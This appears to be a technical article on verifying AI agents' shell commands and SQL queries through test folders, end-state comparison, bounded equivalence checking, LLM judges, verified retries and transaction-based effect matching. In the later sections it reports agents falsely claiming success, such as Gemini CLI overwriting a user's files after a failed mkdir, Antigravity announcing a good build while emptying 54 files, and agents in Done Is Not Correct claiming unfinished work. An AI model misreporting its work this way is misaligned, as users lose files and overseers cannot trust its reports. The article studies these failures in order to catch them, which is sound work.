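The conditions `-mtime +30` and `-mmin +43200` give different results only for files between 30 and 31 days old. A set of eight logs with ages chosen at random between 0 and 400 days has a probability of $1 - (399/400)^8$, or about 2%, of including such a file, so copying a few files from the server is a poor way to build a test folder. The conditions `-mtime +29` and `-mmin +43200` give different results only for a file that is exactly 30 days old, and few users would care about that.

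The first rule for choosing test files is to place one just inside and one just outside every limit in the reference command. Each file has to be closer to the limit than the smallest mistake worth catching. The 29.5- and 30.5-day-old logs catch a limit that is wrong by a day, but not one that is wrong by an hour.

The folder also needs files that meet every condition except one, and ordinary files that the command might handle badly. For the log request, these could be:

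| Test file | Mistake that it exposes |
|---|---|
| `app.log.1`, 45 days old | `-name '*.log*'`, which matches too many names |
| `sub/app.log`, 45 days old | `-maxdepth 1`, which skips subfolders |
| `web server.log`, 45 days old | `find ... \| xargs gzip`, which splits the name at the space |

The test files must include some that a correct command leaves alone. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if a folder contains only `.txt` files, a command that deletes everything and one that deletes only `.txt` files both leave it empty. They point to a remedy from research on database queries: running the commands in several environments. One environment should contain nothing for the command to act on. For example, if `find` matches no files, `find ... | xargs ls` lists the current directory on most Linux systems, because `xargs` runs `ls` once even when it receives no file names.

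Altered versions of the reference command, like those used earlier to test the log check, can also test the folder. If an altered version gives the same result as the reference, the folder needs another file on which their results differ, unless the alteration makes no difference the user would care about.

### Commands that change files

Scripts A, B and C, which do nothing, delete the old logs and compress them, all print nothing when they succeed. A comparison of printed output would call them equivalent. For commands like these, the agent has to run the reference and the candidate on separate copies of the same starting state, then compare the copies:

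```
cp -a /srv/app/logs /tmp/ref
cp -a /srv/app/logs /tmp/new
(cd /tmp/ref && find . -type f -name '*.log' -mmin +43200 -exec gzip {} +)
(cd /tmp/new && find . -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -exec gzip {} +)
diff -r /tmp/ref /tmp/new
```

With the eight logs named `a.log` to `h.log` as before, this prints:

```
Only in /tmp/new: d.log
Only in /tmp/ref: d.log.gz
```

The candidate left the 30.5-day-old log uncompressed. Copying with `cp -a` keeps the original modification times. `cp -r` would give every copy the current time, so neither the candidate nor the reference would find an old log, and the comparison would pass. The agent should therefore confirm that the reference changed something.

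The checker should also run the reference command on two fresh copies of the test directory and compare the results. Any differences, such as random file names or timestamps, don't come from the candidate, so the checker can ignore them. The two runs start at slightly different times, so no test file's age should be within a few minutes of a cutoff in the command. `diff -r` compares names and contents but not permissions, which need the fuller state diff described in the previous section. A command that contains an absolute path such as `/srv/app/logs` would change the real directory instead of the copy, so it should run in a container.

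The candidate command should also reach the shell by the same route as in real use. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran commands written by eight model configurations, first directly and then inside an extra pair of double quotes, as in `ssh server "..."`. The extra quotes lowered the success rate of the same commands by 55 to 73 percentage points. For example, a loop that calls `gzip "$f"` can work in a local test and fail through `ssh`, because the local shell replaces `$f` before `ssh` sends the command.

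When the reference is an old script, a difference may be an improvement. If the old script used `-mtime +30`, a correct replacement will compress one more log in the test folder. The comparison can reveal that log, but the user has to decide whether the old behaviour was a mistake.

### When there is no reference

Without a trusted command, the agent can write several candidates in separate sessions, run each on its own copy of a well-chosen folder, and group them by the end state they produce. Suppose three of five candidates use `-mmin +43200` and two use `-mtime +30`. Their end states differ only in `d.log`, which is 30.5 days old, so the agent has to decide whether that is "older than 30 days". It is, so the agent can discard the two `-mtime +30` candidates. If the request doesn't settle which result is right, the disagreement may point to an ambiguity that the user has to resolve.

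The largest group isn't necessarily right, because models often make the same mistakes. For example, all five candidates could mistakenly use `-mtime +30`, so the agent should still compare the end state they agree on with the request.

Running candidates on a copy also limits accidents. In Westenfelder and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to remove empty folders and added a command that deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that many programs need, which broke the container.

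A model can also judge a script without running it or seeing a reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2025) has a model list what the request requires, describe what the script does, and compare the two in both directions. On 150 Bash tasks, its verdicts matched the results of execution tests more often than those of an earlier model-based judge, by up to 8%. Feeding the verdicts back to the model that wrote the script raised the success rate on 50 system-administration tasks from 72% to 82% for GPT-4o and from 52% to 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. Because this method doesn't run the script, it can get details wrong, such as how `find` counts days, so it suits a first screening before a trial run.

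### From reference commands to tests of the end state

Most of the 2026 evaluations in this area test the end state and accept any command that reaches it. In QuoteBench, a program checks the final files, arguments or version history for each of 56 tasks. Li and colleagues altered correct end states in 197 ways, and the checks rejected all of them. Exit status would have been an unreliable test, since 23% to 47% of the failing runs, depending on the experiment, returned zero. *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 952 Bash tasks, each with its own tests, which a model wrote and people reviewed. The checks in *FACET* (2026), a system that generates terminal tasks, also test final contents and behaviour instead of the sequence of commands. Zhang and colleagues go further with their generated checks for Terminal-Bench and tell the model not to invent a reference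 answer.

Reference commands still help to build such tests. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu et al., 2026) started from 80,870 recordings that developers had shared of their own terminal sessions. A model turned suitable recordings into requests with clean reference scripts. An agent then ran each script in a container, recorded what the script changed, and wrote tests for the resulting state. The tests had to pass for the reference script and fail for both the untouched container and incomplete versions of the script. This produced 1,530 tasks.

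When agents solved these tasks, they rarely used the developers' method. For each success, Chu and colleagues divided the number of program names that appeared in both the agent's script and the reference script by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The median was 21.4%. In one task, the reference extracted login details from recorded network traffic with `ettercap`, while agents used `tshark` and Python. Comparing the commands would have rejected these correct solutions.

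Tests built this way can still have gaps. The incomplete versions leave out steps of the reference, so they show whether the tests detect missing work, but not whether the tests detect a slightly wrong limit.

The older method is still used. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, includes 131 tasks from NL2Bash. A model judges whether each answer is equivalent to the reference command, without running either command. This avoids building an environment for every task. But in Westenfelder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 recognised only about half of the equivalent pairs when it saw the commands alone, so such scores may be too low unless newer judges are much better.

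## Comparing a database query with a reference query

A database query that only reads data is easier to compare with a reference than a shell command is, because its only effect is to return one table of results. Researchers compare queries this way on a large scale to test text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for databases. The two best-known benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, pair each question with a reference query that a person wrote.

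An agent can use the same methods to check its own rewrite of a query that people already trust. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) cites an industrial study of more than 3,100 rewrites that language models had proposed for production queries. About a third returned different results from the original query.

### Execution accuracy

The usual measure is execution accuracy. The checker runs the system's query and the reference query on one test database and accepts the system's query if the results match. The system's score is the share of questions on which its query passes.

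Suppose a user asks for the customers with no orders. The table `customers` lists Ana (number 1), Ben (2) and Chloe (3), and each row of `orders` has a `customer_id`.

```sql
-- reference
SELECT name FROM customers c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders o WHERE o.customer_id = c.id);

-- agent's query
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);
```

The test database has three orders, two from Ana and one from Ben, and both queries return Chloe. Later somebody buys without an account, and the shop stores the order with a `customer_id` of null, SQL's marker for a missing value.

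| Values of `customer_id` in `orders` | Reference | Agent's query |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | Chloe | Chloe |
| 1, 1, 2, null | Chloe | no rows |

For Chloe, the agent's query checks that her ID, 3, is not in the list 1, 1, 2, null. SQL treats the null as an unknown value that might be 3, so the condition is neither true nor false. A query returns only rows for which its condition is true, so a single order without a customer makes this query return nothing.

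Execution accuracy on the first database gave a false pass. But if the schema, which defines the tables and their columns, forbids nulls in `customer_id`, the second database can't occur and the two queries are equivalent. Rejecting the agent's query because of that database would then be a false alarm.

False alarms also come from how a checker compares results. If the agent's query returned each customer's number next to the name, most checkers would reject it, though the user might not mind. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) point out in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* that Spider and BIRD use different rules. Spider ignores column order, while BIRD ignores duplicate rows and so would accept a query that lists Chloe twice. Glass, Subramanian and colleagues, who built a toolkit with more than twelve metrics for such comparisons,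 also found that researchers implement execution-based metrics inconsistently. Because checkers differ in these ways, a score means little unless it is reported with the checker's rules.

### Several test databases

The simplest remedy is to run both queries on more databases. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) introduced a way to choose those databases, now known as test-suite accuracy.

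One way to build test databases is to start by making altered versions of the reference query, each with one change. If the reference asks for people with `age >= 34`, one version has `age > 34` and another has `age >= 33`. A program then fills the tables with random values, mixing in constants from the reference and values close to them, such as 34 and 35. It keeps a database only if the reference and an altered version return different results on it after returning the same results on every earlier database.

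The reference queries for Spider's 1,034 development questions had an average of 94 altered versions each. About 5% of the altered versions went undetected on Spider's own databases. After testing on 1,000 random databases per schema, fewer than 1% were still undetected, and most of those were equivalent to the reference. The final suite had an average of 42 databases per question. Running the reference queries on all of them took 75 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

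Zhong and colleagues then used the suite to rescore 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries passed on the original database but failed on the suite. For the hardest group of questions, the average was 11%.

Some errors show up only when two values happen to match, which is rare in random data. One altered query that went undetected compares a dog's age with the average using `<=` instead of `<`, and only a dog of exactly average age would expose it. The method would probably also accept the `NOT IN` query above. The program fills columns that refer to another table, such as `customer_id`, with values from that table, so they never contain nulls. Zhong and colleagues list a query with `NOT IN` and one with `EXCEPT` as equivalent, which is true only if the second table has no nulls in the relevant column.

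An agent can write a few rows by hand to cover the common cases:

| Row to add | Mistake that it exposes |
|---|---|
| A null in every column that allows one | `NOT IN` with a list that contains a null |
| A second row that ties for first place | `LIMIT 1` where the user wants everyone in first place |
| A value exactly at each limit | `>` instead of `>=` |
| Two different people with the same name | an unnecessary `DISTINCT` |
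| A lap time of "11:00.365", stored as text | sorting times as text, which puts 11 minutes before "1:45.200" |

The last row comes from Jin and Zhu (2026), *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. The reference query was meant to find the slowest lap, but it sorted times as text. The mistake did not show in BIRD's data until Jin and Zhu added the lap in this row.

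### Bounded equivalence checking

Instead of hoping that a test database contains the right row, a checker can search for a database on which the two queries disagree. Bounded equivalence checking does this for all databases up to a certain size. Two queries $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are equivalent up to the bound $K$ if

$$Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \quad \text{for every valid database } D \text{ with at most } K \text{ rows per table},$$

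where $Q(D)$ is the result of running $Q$ on $D$.

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, built a tool that applies this to text-to-SQL benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Set the number of rows per table, starting with one.
2. Fill the tables with unknowns instead of values.
3. Write each query's result as a logical formula about those unknowns.
4. Add a formula stating that the two results differ, and pass everything to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true.
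5. If the solver finds such values, put them into a real database and run both queries on it. If the results do differ, this counterexample database settles the matter.
6. If no such values exist, allow one more row per table and repeat, up to a limit of five.

For the customers, one row per table is enough. Let $c$ be the customer's number and $o$ the `customer_id` of the only order. The reference returns the customer if

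$$o = \text{null} \ \lor\ o \neq c,$$

and the agent's query returns the customer if

$$o \neq \text{null} \ \land\ o \neq c.$$

The two conditions disagree exactly when $o$ is null, so the solver's counterexample is one customer and one order without a customer. If the schema forbids nulls in that column, the checker adds $o \neq \text{null}$ to the formulas, and the solver finds no counterexample with one row or more.

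Klopfenstein and colleagues ran SpotIt on the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for BIRD's 1,533 development questions, including only those that had passed the official test. SpotIt took less than four seconds on average to find a counterexample. In a second version, they also tried every counterexample found for one system on the queries of the other nine.

| System | Official test | SpotIt | SpotIt with shared counterexamples |
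|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL + XiYanSQL | 71.32% (1st) | 58.80% (3rd) | 57.82% (4th) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2nd) | 59.84% (1st) | 59.13% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3rd) | 55.87% (6th) | 55.02% (6th) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4th) | 59.45% (2nd) | 59.00% (2nd) |

SpotIt lowered the scores of all ten systems by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and sharing the counterexamples lowered them by up to one more point. The systems ranked seventh to tenth kept their ranks. The counterexamples show only that a query differs from the reference, and the reference was often wrong, as described below, so the lower scores don't mean that a tenth of all the queries were wrong.

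A pass also doesn't prove that the two queries are equivalent. Suppose the user wants customers with more than ten orders, and the agent writes `COUNT(*) >= 10` instead of `COUNT(*) > 10`. The two differ only for a customer with exactly ten orders, so a search with at most five rows per table can't tell them apart. Klopfenstein and colleagues found few extra counterexamples beyond three rows, but that reflects the queries in BIRD. A query also passes if SpotIt's solver runs out of time or if the query uses features that SpotIt doesn't support. SpotIt could handle 94% to 97% of each system's queries for BIRD, but only 61% and 51% of the queries that two systems wrote for Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark.

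Some counterexamples are false. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) reran counterexamples from several verification tools on a real database and found that between 0.61% and 24.43% of them, depending on the tool, showed no difference between the two queries. One pair of queries gave different results on MySQL but the same result on SQLite, so the confirmation in step 5 has to use the database system on which the query will run.

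Other counterexamples do show that the queries differ, but only on databases that could never occur in the user's data. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) infers rules from example databases, has a language model review them, and searches only for databases that obey them. If no order so far lacks a customer, such a tool might infer that every order must have one and accept the `NOT IN` query. An agent should ask the user about a rule like that, or look for it in the schema, before relying on it.

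The search can handle more than two queries at once. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) describes a verifier that puts 100 queries into a single formula and looks for a database on which they fall into groups with different results. This would be useful when an agent has written several candidate queries and needs to find out how their results differ.

Running a query and its reference query takes little time, so it makes sense to do that first and compare the results. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes training a model this way. Only if the results match does a bounded check follow, limited to two rows per table and 30 seconds.

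### Proof for restricted kinds of query

The strongest remedy is a proof that the two queries return the same result on databases of every size. In the customers example, if `customer_id` is never null, `NOT EXISTS` requires that no order has the customer's number, and `NOT IN` requires that every order has a number different from the customer's. These conditions are equivalent for any number of orders.

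Automatic provers translate both queries into algebraic expressions and try to show that the expressions are equal. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* explains that each prover covers only part of SQL and that none can prove that two queries differ. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the queries are equivalent. Zhong and colleagues note that the provers of their time couldn't express sorting or comparisons of decimal numbers, both of which are common in reports.

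*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* argues that bounded checking lacks a computable number of rows $B$ such that any two queries that differ will differ on some database with at most $B$ rows per table. Given such a number, finding no difference up to $B$ rows would prove the queries equivalent. No such number can exist for SQL as a whole, because query equivalence is undecidable in general, as it is for shell commands, but one could exist for a restricted class of queries.

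Bounded checking will be more useful for most agents, because it accepts more kinds of query and, when two queries differ, gives the user a concrete database on which they return different results. A proof is worth the extra effort for a query that runs unattended for years on growing tables, if a prover supports that query.

### Asking a language model

A language model can compare two queries without a test database or a solver. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, tested GPT-4 models as judges, mainly for queries on Dataverse, a Microsoft platform for business data. Their program first compares the text of the queries and calls the model only if this doesn't show that they are equivalent. Because the model's verdicts vary, the program asks for three on each pair. If they differ, it can ask for two more and take the majority.

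The researchers first tested the judge on 77 pairs of queries that people had labelled, most of them equivalent. The judge was right 95% of the time when it called a pair equivalent, but only 64% of the time when it called a pair different. After several rounds of improvement, it judged all these pairs correctly, but the researchers had used them for tuning, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would judge new pairs.

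Zeng and colleagues then wrote 80 equivalent and 80 non-equivalent pairs of queries to cover common patterns. GPT-4o had trouble when one query used a subquery (a query nested inside another) and the other used a join (which combines two tables). They added a step that rewrites subqueries as joins, and told the model to imagine a small database, work out both queries' results, then change the data to try to make the results differ.

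| | First version | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs recognised, of 80 | 49 | 76 |
| Non-equivalent pairs recognised, of 80 | 72 | 67 |

The changes removed 27 false alarms and added five false passes. Zeng and colleagues consider this kind of trade acceptable for business users, who lose more when a checker rejects a useful query than when it accepts a slightly flawed one. But the rewriting step may remove a difference that the judge should notice. The usual way to write "customers with no orders" as a join behaves like `NOT EXISTS`, so if the step turns a `NOT IN` query into that join, the judge can no longer find the problem with nulls.

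The labels may have the same weakness. One pair that Zeng and colleagues give as an example of equivalence lists employees as active or inactive:

```sql
SELECT name, CASE WHEN active = 1 THEN 'Active' ELSE 'Inactive' END
FROM employees;

SELECT name, 'Active' FROM employees WHERE active = 1
UNION ALL
SELECT name, 'Inactive' FROM employees WHERE active = 0;
```

If an employee's `active` value is null, the first query lists the employee as inactive and the second leaves them out. A judge that noticed this difference would have lost a point.

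These GPT-4 models are several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. An agent can also ask the model for a database on which the two queries should differ and run both on it, which is more useful than asking for a verdict. Different results prove that the queries differ, and if the results match, the agent can discard the suggestion in a few seconds.

### When the reference is wrong

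All these methods measure agreement with the reference, so they flag correct queries as wrong when the reference contains an error. Klopfenstein and colleagues manually checked a random sample of 50 counterexamples. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference was wrong in most of the rest. On 36 questions, the queries of all ten systems passed the official test but turned out to differ from the reference. The reference was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

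One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a protein, where the codes `-` and `+-` mean normal. The reference query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the string `'+-'` as false, so the condition excludes only `-`. On BIRD's own data, this happened not to change the answer.

Jin and Zhu audited the benchmarks using an agent running OpenAI's o3, which examined each question and its reference query and ran test queries on the database. People who know SQL then reviewed everything the agent had flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development questions, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. More than half of the faulty examples in each set came from a misunderstanding of the data, such as counting school districts as schools.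 Others came from wrong facts about the world. One BIRD reference query uses enrolment from kindergarten to grade 12 to answer a question about grades 1 to 12.

Auditors disagree about how many references are wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of BIRD's development examples, about 27%, while Jin and Zhu changed 48 of 100 drawn at random from the same set. Much of the difference may come from how strictly each auditor treats vague questions, which Jin and Zhu count as errors.

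To measure the effect, they reran 16 text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions of those 100 examples. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another, OpenSearch-SQL, fell from second to eleventh. Correcting the reference alone turned 12 CHESS failures into passes, and in 11 of these, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points between two agents could be due to chance, so the exact ranks matter less than the size of the shifts.

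An empty result can be a sign that a query is wrong. Renggli and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 reference queries in Spider's test set that return no rows were wrong. One was meant to find cinemas that show no film, but it compared the film's name with the text `'null'`, which is not the name of any film. An agent that gets an empty result from its own query or from the reference should confirm that the data contains nothing that fits the request.

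### Several fair readings

Sometimes the reference is right but isn't the only right answer. Renggli and colleagues give the question "What is the first name of the oldest person?" If two people share the highest age, one query returns both names and another returns one of them at random. The question assumes a single oldest person, so it doesn't settle which query is right. *SALUS* (2026), which presents a system for finding errors in such benchmarks, counts a similar case as a plain error. A BIRD question asks for the account numbers of all clients who meet a condition, but the reference ends in `LIMIT 1` and returns only one.

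Nulls and duplicates cause similar disputes. One Spider question asks for sculptures that are not in gallery 226. The reference query leaves out a sculpture whose location is null, although it isn't recorded as being in that gallery. About 7% of the reference queries in Spider's test set remove duplicates from their final result, but few of the matching questions ask for that. For the BIRD question "How many male patients", the reference query counts examinations, while a generated query counted people. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both, because the first count suits someone measuring the hospital's workload.

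*NL2SQLBench* (2026), which also found references that return the wrong columns, recommends checking each query against several accepted ones. This prevents false alarms in a benchmark, where no user is available to explain the question. For an agent working for a real user, it can cause false passes, because a query may match an accepted reading of the question that the user didn't intend. The agent can instead use the counterexample to ask the user a question, such as "One order has no customer. Should Chloe still appear in the list of customers without orders?" This is similar to TiCoder's questions about test cases. The agent can then use the answer to choose which query to keep.

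### Queries that change data

Almost all of this research concerns queries that only read data. BIRD Mini-Dev, for example, contains only `SELECT` queries. Statements that change data return no rows unless written to do so, so execution accuracy would accept almost any of them. Suppose the user wants to mark customers with no orders as inactive, and the database contains an order with no customer.

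| Statement | Rows returned | `customers` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `UPDATE customers SET active = 0 WHERE` + the `NOT EXISTS` condition | none | Chloe inactive |
| The same with the `NOT IN` condition | none | unchanged |
| `DELETE FROM customers` | none | empty |

The `NOT IN` version raises no error and does nothing, like script A. As with shell commands that change files, the checker has to run each statement on its own copy, then compare the copies, here table by table. In SQLite, this takes a few lines:

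```python
import sqlite3
from collections import Counter

def tables_after(path, statement):
    copy = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    sqlite3.connect(path).backup(copy)           # never touch the original
    copy.execute("PRAGMA foreign_keys = ON")     # apply cascading deletes
    copy.execute(statement)
    names = [row[0] for row in copy.execute(
        "SELECT name FROM sqlite_master WHERE type = 'table'")]
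    return {n: Counter(copy.execute(f'SELECT * FROM "{n}"')) for n in names}

result = tables_after("test.db", reference)
assert result != tables_after("test.db", "SELECT 1")    # it changes something
assert result == tables_after("test.db", candidate)
```

`Counter` records how often each row occurs, so the comparison detects differences in duplicates but ignores row order. The program compares every table, because deleting a customer can also delete that customer's orders if the schema cascades deletes. Like any other diff of database tables, it needs exceptions for timestamps and generated numbers.

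The test database matters as much as it does for reading queries. Without the order that has no customer, both updates mark Chloe as inactive and the comparison passes. To search for such a case, the agent can rewrite an update as a query that returns the table's new contents:

```sql
SELECT id, name,
       CASE WHEN id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders)
            THEN 0 ELSE active END AS active
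FROM customers;
```

If the agent rewrites the reference the same way, a bounded checker can compare the two, and one customer and one order are again enough to show that they differ. The rewritten query leaves out triggers, which are changes the database makes automatically after an update. If the table has any, only running the update on a copy will show their effects.

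## Acting on the verdict: accept, undo, retry or ask

During a live run, the verdict of a check decides whether the agent keeps the changes, undoes them, tries again or asks the user. The check needs an "inconclusive" verdict as well as "achieved" and "not achieved", because sometimes the result can't be determined. Suppose the log directory is on a network drive that stops responding just after the script finishes. A check that counts this as a pass may hide the loss of five logs. A check that counts it as a failure prompts the agent to run the script again. Rerunning it does little harm to logs, but if the script had sent a payment, the customer might pay twice.

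| Verdict | What the check found | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | every clause holds | keep the changes and start the next step |
| Not achieved | a definite fault, such as an uncompressed old log | undo the changes, then repair the script or ask |
| Cannot tell | too little evidence to decide | change nothing, look again after a pause, then ask |

The log check can produce all three verdicts by separating faults in the result from faults in the checking:

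```python
try:
    check(before, snapshot("/srv/app"), old)
    verdict = "achieved"
except (AssertionError, EOFError, gzip.BadGzipFile, zlib.error):
    verdict = "not achieved"       # a fault in the result
except Exception:
    verdict = "cannot tell"        # a fault in the checking
```

The middle group includes the errors Python raises when unpacking a damaged `.gz` file. Any other error, such as a permission error, shows only that the check didn't work.

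### Retrying a call that may have worked

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) studies calls to outside services that fail partway. A service may do the work but reply too late, do the work but show the old data for a while, or do only part of the work. It may also refuse because somebody else has just changed the data.

Their remedy is a wrapper, a small program between the agent and its tools. When the reply to a call is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then runs a verifier, which only reads the state and returns True, False or Unknown. The wrapper reports success on True, resends the call on False, and keeps waiting on Unknown. Every attempt uses the same idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

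The wrapper was tested in a simulator with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The baseline agent retried after an error without checking the state first. The baseline agent and the agent with the wrapper could each retry a call once. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

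| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, check first | Runs with repeated effects, blind retry | Runs with repeated effects, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

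Checking first clearly reduced repeated effects at the high fault level. The paper claims a significant reduction in every setting, but in its own table the differences for the customer task at the low and medium levels just miss the usual threshold for significance. Runs could succeed every time and still repeat an effect in one run out of five, probably because the postcondition the paper prints for the customer task covers the account's status and activation time but not whether only one message was sent. If an action must happen exactly once, the postcondition has to include that.

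In a separate trial on the customer task, the agent succeeded in about 58% of runs when it retried blindly, 72% when it checked and then retried, and 80% when it checked but never retried. Mansoor and colleagues treat the last two results as comparable and conclude that most of the benefit comes from checking, since every retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

The algorithm as printed has two weaknesses that anyone copying it should fix. It runs the verifier only after an ambiguous reply, so it doesn't check a call that reports success after doing half the work. And if the verifier still returns Unknown when the retries run out, the wrapper reports failure, so the agent never receives the "cannot tell" verdict and may start the whole job again.

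### Reading the state back after each write

To catch false reports of success, the agent can read back whatever it has just written before it takes a step that depends on it. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had destroyed his files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a folder failed, the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its move commands then overwrote all but one file. A copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage quotes the agent's own explanation: "The mkdir command to create the destination folder likely failed silently". That explanation is a guess by the model, and Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands and had analysed them with the help of AI. Linux has the same trap, though:

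```
mv f.log.gz archive    # no such folder, so this renames the file
mv g.log.gz archive    # overwrites it
mv h.log.gz archive    # overwrites it again
```

All three commands exit with zero, and only the last log survives, under the name `archive`. The line `test -d archive || exit 1` before the first move would have stopped the script.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that checking the state before an agent reports its result (a postcondition check) raised a score for correct final reports by 0.28 over 144 matched pairs of runs. The gain was 0.48 for a DeepSeek model and 0.35 for a Qwen model, but there was no gain for a GPT model.

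Agents may skip optional checks. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents with a single attempt at a computer-aided design task claimed to have finished in 153 of 156 runs, but only 64% of those claims were right. When the system enforced checking, 96% of claims were right. With the same feedback but the older, looser rule for claiming completion, only 68% were right, which suggests that requiring checks matters as well as providing feedback.

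The check also has to come after the last write. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that the tool announced a successful build, but a batch edit run after the build ruined about 54 files. The edit opened each file for writing, which empties it, before reading its contents.

Reading back has one large gap because the agent reads only what it meant to change. If a database also inserts a row somewhere else, reading the updated row won't show it.

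### Holding the changes until they match

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closes that gap for databases with a system called EffectMatch, which relies on transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database either makes permanent together (a commit) or discards together (a rollback). In the paper's example, an agent has to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid".

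1. Before the run, the application lists the approved changes. Here there is only one, the new status of invoice 4711.
2. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current data and to a single execution. If somebody blocklists the vendor in the meantime, the approval lapses.
3. It confirms that it can either observe or block every route by which the command could leave a lasting change. If it finds a route that it can't classify, it refuses to run the command.
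4. It runs the agent's SQL command inside a transaction and holds the transaction open.
5. It collects the changes from audit records that the database writes for every registered table. A database trigger has also inserted a notification that nobody approved.
6. It compares the observed changes with the approved ones, finds an extra one and rolls back both. The invoice is still pending, and the notification table is empty.
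7. It saves the rejection to disk. Later processes read it and don't start the work that depends on the payment, although the SQL command itself returned success.

Write $A$ for the approved changes and $E$ for the observed ones. In the example,

$$A = \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \to \text{paid}\}, \qquad E = A \uplus \{\text{insert notification for 4711}\},$$

where $\uplus$ joins two collections and keeps repeated items. EffectMatch gives the verdict

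$$\begin{cases} \text{exact} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E = A, \\ \text{diverged} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A, \\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{if EffectMatch can't establish that } E \text{ is complete.} \end{cases}$$

Only an exact match leads to a commit. Before committing, EffectMatch checks again that the data and the configuration haven't changed since the comparison.

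A simple version of steps 4 to 6 fits in a short program for SQLite, assuming that the invoice table has only a number and a status:

```python
import sqlite3

approved = {                                # fixed before the run
    ("removed", "invoices", (4711, "pending")),
    ("added",   "invoices", (4711, "paid")),
}

def rows(db):
    return {(t, row) for t in ("invoices", "notifications")
            for row in db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {t}")}

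db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db", isolation_level=None)
db.execute("BEGIN IMMEDIATE")               # nobody else can write now
before = rows(db)
db.execute(statement)                       # one statement from the agent
after = rows(db)
observed = ({("removed", *r) for r in before - after} |
            {("added", *r) for r in after - before})
db.execute("COMMIT" if observed == approved else "ROLLBACK")
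```

This program monitors only the two tables its author listed. It also lacks the one-use approval, the search for unobserved routes and the saved decision.

### How EffectMatch performed

Zhang and colleagues took twelve public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. Before any run, they wrote out the approved changes for each task, based on the request, the initial data and the business rules. They then replayed correct runs and runs with planted faults, three times each. One comparison system saved every result, and another discarded a result only if a tool had reported an error. The table shows how many results each system saved.

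| Kind of run, 36 of each | Wrong results among them | No check | Undo on a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 36 saved | 36 saved | 36 saved |
| One write left out | 36 | 36 wrong saved | 36 wrong saved | none wrong saved |
| One write repeated | 9 | 9 wrong saved | 9 wrong saved | none wrong saved |
| A value altered | 36 | 36 wrong saved | 36 wrong saved | none wrong saved |
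| An extra field changed | 36 | 36 wrong saved | 36 wrong saved | none wrong saved |

EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results, which came from 39 combinations of task and fault. In the other 27 runs, repeating a write left the right end state, and EffectMatch kept the changes. The system that undid changes on a tool error discarded the changes in 12 of those 27 runs.

On a wider set of 206 tasks, EffectMatch saved all 618 correct runs and no wrong ones. Undoing a run whenever a tool returned an error lost 21 correct runs in which the agent had recovered. The approved result for each task was the saved outcome of an earlier correct run, so this test measures how well EffectMatch enforces a given target, not how well anyone can write one.

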